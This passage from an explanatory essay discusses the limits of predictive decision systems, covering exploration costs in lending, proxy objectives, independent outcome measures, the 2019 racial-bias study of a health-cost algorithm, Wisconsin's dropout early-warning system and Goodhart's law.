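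Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that few of the standard data sets researchers use include the predictions this method needs.

### Who pays for the evidence

Organisations have good reasons to avoid exploring. In the lending experiment, the bank pays for every default, while much of the benefit goes to people it would otherwise have rejected. Competitors may also benefit, because other lenders can see when a borrower has repaid. A manager would have to explain 38 defaults this year, but not the profit missed by rejecting people who would have repaid. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list further reasons not to randomise predictions, including possible harm to users and other people, and the commercial value of always giving the best prediction. In their credit example, exploring would mean assigning interest rates at random to see how they affect repayment, which they say lending regulation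 currently rules out.

Platforms explore more readily, because a bad guess usually leads to nothing worse than an ignored title. Netflix logs the probability of showing items other than its top choice, and the Chinese video app showed its bedtime clips to a random tenth of its users. Lenders have explored too. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used a randomised trial with repayment data on loans that no scorecard had filtered, so a lender had accepted extra defaults to get the data. The Los Angeles police used an analyst's maps instead of the algorithm's on randomly chosen days, which tested the forecasts without leaving the city unpatrolled.

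Randomizing some decisions would be wrong no matter how much we could learn from it. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) uses recovery after cardiac arrest as its case study, where a hospital can't choose at random whose life support to withdraw. Randomly continuing life support is less obviously wrong, but it could mean keeping patients alive against their wishes. Statistical substitutes for randomization are also weak here because, as Shen and colleagues point out, whether a patient's outcome gets recorded depends on the same prognostic judgments that the model is meant to support.

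The direction of the random decision also matters. Approving a rejected applicant gives that person something they asked for, although a default could leave them in debt with a damaged credit record. Jailing a defendant whom a judge would have released seriously harms that person for the sake of data, and it doesn't produce the missing outcome. Releasing a defendant whom a judge would have jailed frees that person and does produce the outcome, but any risk falls on other people, who have not agreed to take part.

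Refusing to explore also raises ethical problems, because organisations then tend to replace the missing outcomes with estimates. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) considers defendants who were denied bail and whose likelihood of missing court is estimated by a statistical method. A defendant can't readily challenge that estimate, because nobody can demonstrate what they would have done if released. The paper adds that such methods can spread responsibility between judges and developers, which makes the decision even harder to contest. A small experiment that gives people a chance they would otherwise be denied may be easier to defend than years of decisions based on guesses about them.

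### A sound experiment on the wrong outcome

All these methods recover only the specified outcome for decisions that people did not make. A lender can learn that 10% of its rejected applicants would have defaulted, but not whether the loans would have helped the other 90%. Contraction has the same limit, since it compares judges and models on one recorded outcome. A judge who is especially concerned about violent crime, or about racial inequality in jailing, may look worse in that comparison because of decisions that serve those aims.

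Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) warn that missing outcomes and errors in how a proxy measures the goal can interact. Correcting only for the missing outcomes can even lead an organisation to a worse decision. Suppose the employment office runs its experiment in world 1 and finds that the course adds 30 jobs per 100 low scorers but only five per 100 high scorers. It moves all the places to the low scorers and gains 25 jobs per round. If only three of the 30 extra jobs among low scorers last a year, while all five among high scorers do, the move loses two lasting jobs per round, even though the office based it on a properly randomised experiment.

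## Checking the objective against a measure the system does not influence

If the employment office repeated its experiment and measured the results with the same count of jobs, it would make the same mistake. To discover the mistake, it needs a second measure that its system neither predicts nor records, such as whether people are still in work a year later.

### What a second measure needs

A second measure helps only if it is closer to the intended goal than the specified objective is. If the office wants people to have secure work, employment after a year meets this condition, but even a carefully run questionnaire about whether people enjoyed the course does not.

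The office's decisions also must not affect how the measure is collected. If course tutors stay in touch with former students and report their jobs, the office will hear about more jobs among people who took the course, even if the course did nothing. Tax records avoid this problem, because employers report wages whether or not the office helped the worker. They also cover the people the office turned away. Following up only with course graduates could show that their jobs last, but not whether the office gave the places to the right people.

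The measure can contain errors, as long as they don't distort the comparison. In the office's experiment, the course added five lasting jobs per 100 high scorers and three per 100 low scorers. If the follow-up misses a tenth of the jobs in both groups, the office sees gains of 4.5 and 2.7 and still learns that high scorers benefit more. If the follow-up misses only jobs held by high scorers who moved to other cities, and those are half of the high scorers' jobs, the office sees gains of 2.5 and 3 and wrongly concludes that low scorers benefit more.

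Even when the data are collected independently, the system can change the outcome, as it did at the radiotherapy centre. To check whether a model picks the right people, an analyst therefore needs a measure that barely changes when someone acts on the predictions.

### Surveys, tests and later outcomes

| Outside measure | Mistake it could expose | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of crime victims | A forecast follows patrols or reporting habits instead of crime | Drug possession and other offences without a victim; people who don't answer |
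| Disease test on a random sample | A model has learned whom doctors test, not who is ill | Whether treatment would have helped |
| Users' later reflection | People regret what they clicked on or approved of | People who have left; people whose standards the system changed |
| Long-run outcome, such as graduation | An early gain fades | What would have happened otherwise; mistakes made while waiting |

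Victim surveys ask residents about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. To estimate a burglary rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a city would need answers from about 1,100 households. Doing this in each of 100 neighbourhoods would take about 110,000 households, and PredPol's boxes are much smaller than neighbourhoods. A city could realistically use a survey to find out whether its forecasts miss crime in a large district, but not to check one day's map.

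Testing for a rare disease has a similar problem. If one in 200 of the patients doctors normally leave untested has the disease, a random sample of 1,000 of them will contain about five cases, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. The test also has to be safe enough to give to people with no particular reason to have it, which may be true of a blood test but probably not of an invasive heart examination.

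Users who are asked to reflect later can report regret that their clicks don't show, though their stated preferences are only a partial guide to their welfare. A platform would need to survey a random sample that includes people who have stopped using it. Otherwise the results would leave out its most dissatisfied users.

Long-run outcomes are often closest to the goal, but they arrive late. In 2020–21, Wisconsin predicted which eighth-graders would finish high school on time using a model trained on pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If the wrong pupils had received help in 2020, graduation records would not have shown it for about four years.

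### Cost and illness in a health algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, exposed the flaw in the algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for need. They did so by comparing its predictions with how ill patients were. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, and link them to patients' medical records.

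Health systems used the scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor considered whether the programme would help. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year.

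The researchers studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the scores with the next year's costs, and then with the number of active chronic conditions in the patients' health records:

| Patients with the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
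| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same algorithm score had nearly the same costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. Blood pressure and laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia showed the same pattern. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs ranked them lower. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust.

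They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which are not available when an algorithm makes its predictions, so 46.5% is an optimistic estimate of what a better target could achieve.

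A second experiment gives a more realistic guide. The researchers trained three models in the same way on different targets and tested them on patients kept out of training. The table describes the patients in roughly the top 3% of each model's scores:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
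| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what it was trained to predict. A manager who judged all three by cost would therefore keep the cost model, even though predicting chronic conditions instead nearly doubles the Black share of the group selected.

The comparison with illness would be unreliable if the programme had quickly changed patients' health, because the scores helped decide who entered it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind. The comparison still has a weakness, because patients usually need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so their records may understate how ill they were. If so, the true gap is larger than the one in the study.

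Doctors' judgment did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within the same bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to release an improved algorithm based on this work, but the paper predates any release and can't show whether patients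 received better care. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the product as Optum's ImpactPro and still lists health care costs as its target. That listing relies on the 2019 study, so it doesn't show whether the target later changed.

The study found an objective mismatch without tracing a feedback loop. Its method would still work if there were a loop, as long as the loop did not also distort the illness records.

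### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Unlike the health algorithm, which predicted the wrong outcome, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicts the outcome the state wants to improve, on-time graduation. Its objective can still be wrong, because predicting who will graduate is different from helping more pupils graduate.

DEWS began in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, family income and the make-up of the school, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating on time. It labels each pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but lets the schools decide what help to give.

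*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders whose outcomes were known. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. Effective help could partly explain why the scores underestimated graduation rates. But among white pupils with scores near 0.35, about 80% graduated, a gap that is probably much too large for help alone to explain.

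The predictions for non-white pupils were closer to the truth, but this put them at a disadvantage. Non-white pupils whose graduation rate was also 80% had scores near 0.6, so a school that worked upwards from the lowest score would first reach white pupils with the same graduation rate.

To estimate whether the warnings helped, the researchers used the sharp boundary between labels. DEWS adds a margin, usually 0.03, to each score and labels a pupil high risk if the result is below 0.785. A pupil who scores 0.754 is therefore high risk and one who scores 0.756 is moderate risk, although the two are nearly identical. If the label leads to effective help, graduation should be higher just below the boundary than just above it. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It estimates

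Y = α + τH + γ(u − t) + β(u − t)H

where Y is 1 if the pupil graduates on time, u is the score plus its margin, t is the cut-off of 0.785, and H is 1 for pupils below the cut-off. The terms γ and β fit a straight line on each side, and τ is the jump between the two lines at the cut-off. A similar comparison uses the boundary between low and moderate risk. The researchers included only pupils within 0.01 of a cut-off, in districts that used the system at least once a year.

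| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

The warnings may have helped, but the data are also consistent with no effect. About 11% of the state's 65,000 pupils per grade receive the high-risk label. If the estimate at the boundary applied to all of them, there would be about 340 more graduates a year, with a range from about 140 fewer to 830 more. The AUC of 0.80 doesn't narrow that range.

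With about twice as many pupils near the boundary, the confidence interval around an estimate of 4.8 points would have excluded zero. Even then, the estimate would apply only to those pupils, and would compare the effects of two labels rather than a state with DEWS and one without it. Randomised trials of other early-warning systems also offer limited support. A US Department of Education trial in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

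Perdomo and colleagues also tested how much information about individual pupils improved the predictions. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils the full model scored lowest, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the simpler model scored lowest. The full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to either group produces the same number of extra graduates.

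That argument depends on the help working equally well in both groups, which the study could not establish. School-level targeting also overlooks some pupils who struggle in successful schools. But it allows help for a whole school, such as smaller classes, as well as for individuals. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools was a much more actionable way to improve graduation. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts.

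### Predicting an outcome or the effect of an action

A risk score ranks people by their expected outcome, E[Y | x]. A school with limited tutoring needs to know how much the tutoring would change that outcome:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

Here x is what the school knows about a pupil, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without tutoring. Liu and colleagues argue that people who design such systems should start from this question and treat a model as part of a policy that changes decisions and outcomes. They would compare that policy with what the organisation would otherwise do, such as follow fixed eligibility rules. An improvement after deployment isn't enough to show that the model caused it. New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessments, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools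 from that of wider reforms.

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. They raise seven objections, including poor proxies, limits to predictability and the difficulty of contesting a decision. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until developers justify them.

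One objection from Wang and colleagues is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a judge may set higher bail for a defendant with a high predicted risk of reoffending, but the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. Kleinberg, Obermeyer and two co-authors had argued in 2015 that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Their example is deciding whether to take an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the decision doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem where the best action could be chosen without causal knowledge.

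Even the umbrella example relies on causal knowledge, because everyone already knows that umbrellas keep off the rain. In medicine, if trials show that a drug cuts every patient's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it prevents ten heart attacks among 100 patients at 40% risk, but only two or three among 100 patients at 10% risk. Doctors can then use a risk score to choose whom to treat, as long as it predicts each patient's risk without the drug. Wisconsin has no comparable evidence about how much its schools' efforts help high-risk pupils.

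In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) would keep individual predictions but make a separate one for each possible decision. They discuss a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The model had learned from records in which doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that admitted only patients with a high predicted risk would have sent asthmatic patients home. Predicting each patient's risk separately at home and in hospital could prevent this mistake.

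Such predictions could also settle some political disputes. Zezulka and Genin describe officials who want to give training places to jobseekers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment because they believe people at high risk won't benefit. Others want to help those at highest risk first. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help high-risk jobseekers more, although these jobseekers had been less likely to get the best programmes. If that estimate is right, giving high-risk jobseekers priority would satisfy both sides.

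Individual benefit is hard to estimate reliably. The Wisconsin study could not estimate even one average effect precisely with 1,888 pupils, and estimating a different effect for each pupil takes far more data. An organisation without that much data may do better with a simple rule than with precise-looking estimates of individual benefit.

The case for a complete presumption against these systems is weaker than the case for asking developers for evidence. Wang and colleagues chose their eight examples because they were consequential, and some of the evidence against them is partial or circumstantial, so the study shows ways such systems fail but not how often they do. The rules and human judgments that a model replaces may also lack evidence, and Wang and colleagues accept that policy evaluation is rare because it is slow and expensive. If officials require proof only for the model, they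 could protect an old rule that works worse. But more than half of American public schools had adopted some form of early-warning system by 2015, before anyone had strong evidence that these systems raised graduation rates. Requiring evidence before adoption could have produced it sooner.

### When the outside measure becomes a target

Training the system on a better measure may improve it, as it did when the health algorithm's target included illness as well as cost. But the measure then becomes less useful as an independent check.

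Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Wang and colleagues give the example of a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. Younger patients would usually score higher, so people with failing kidneys would have less incentive to delay the failure, though this doesn't establish that they would neglect their health. Similarly, if a state rewarded schools for their graduation rates, a school could lower its standards to graduate more pupils, and the records would look the same as if its pupils had learned more.

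A measure can also lose its independence without anyone gaming it. Suppose a hospital adopts chronic conditions as its new target. It has 200 patients with four conditions each and enrols half of them in its programme. Nurses see the enrolled patients often, so 90% of their conditions are recorded, compared with 60% for the others. Enrolled patients therefore have an average of 3.6 recorded conditions, and the others have 2.4. A model trained on these records gives higher scores to people like those already in the programme. The hospital enrols similar patients again, and its choice appears correct when it compares the scores with recorded illness.

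Repeated checking causes a different problem, because developers can end up selecting a lucky result even though the measure itself hasn't changed. Suppose they test 20 new versions of a model against an outside measure, and none is better than the old one. If each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will appear better.

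The reported 84% reduction in bias should be treated with similar caution. The new target included predicted health, and the test counted chronic conditions. If the health prediction was also based on chronic conditions, as in the researchers' own experiments, the test was no longer fully independent of the training. The reduction could still be real, but blood pressure or laboratory results would be a stronger check if the new target did not use them.

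A hospital could preserve such a check by measuring blood pressure in a new random sample of patients each year, including patients outside the programme, and keeping the results out of training and staff targets. The nurses taking the measurements would not need to know anyone's score. The hospital would give up data that might improve its model and would still need other measures for illnesses that don't affect blood pressure, such as depression.
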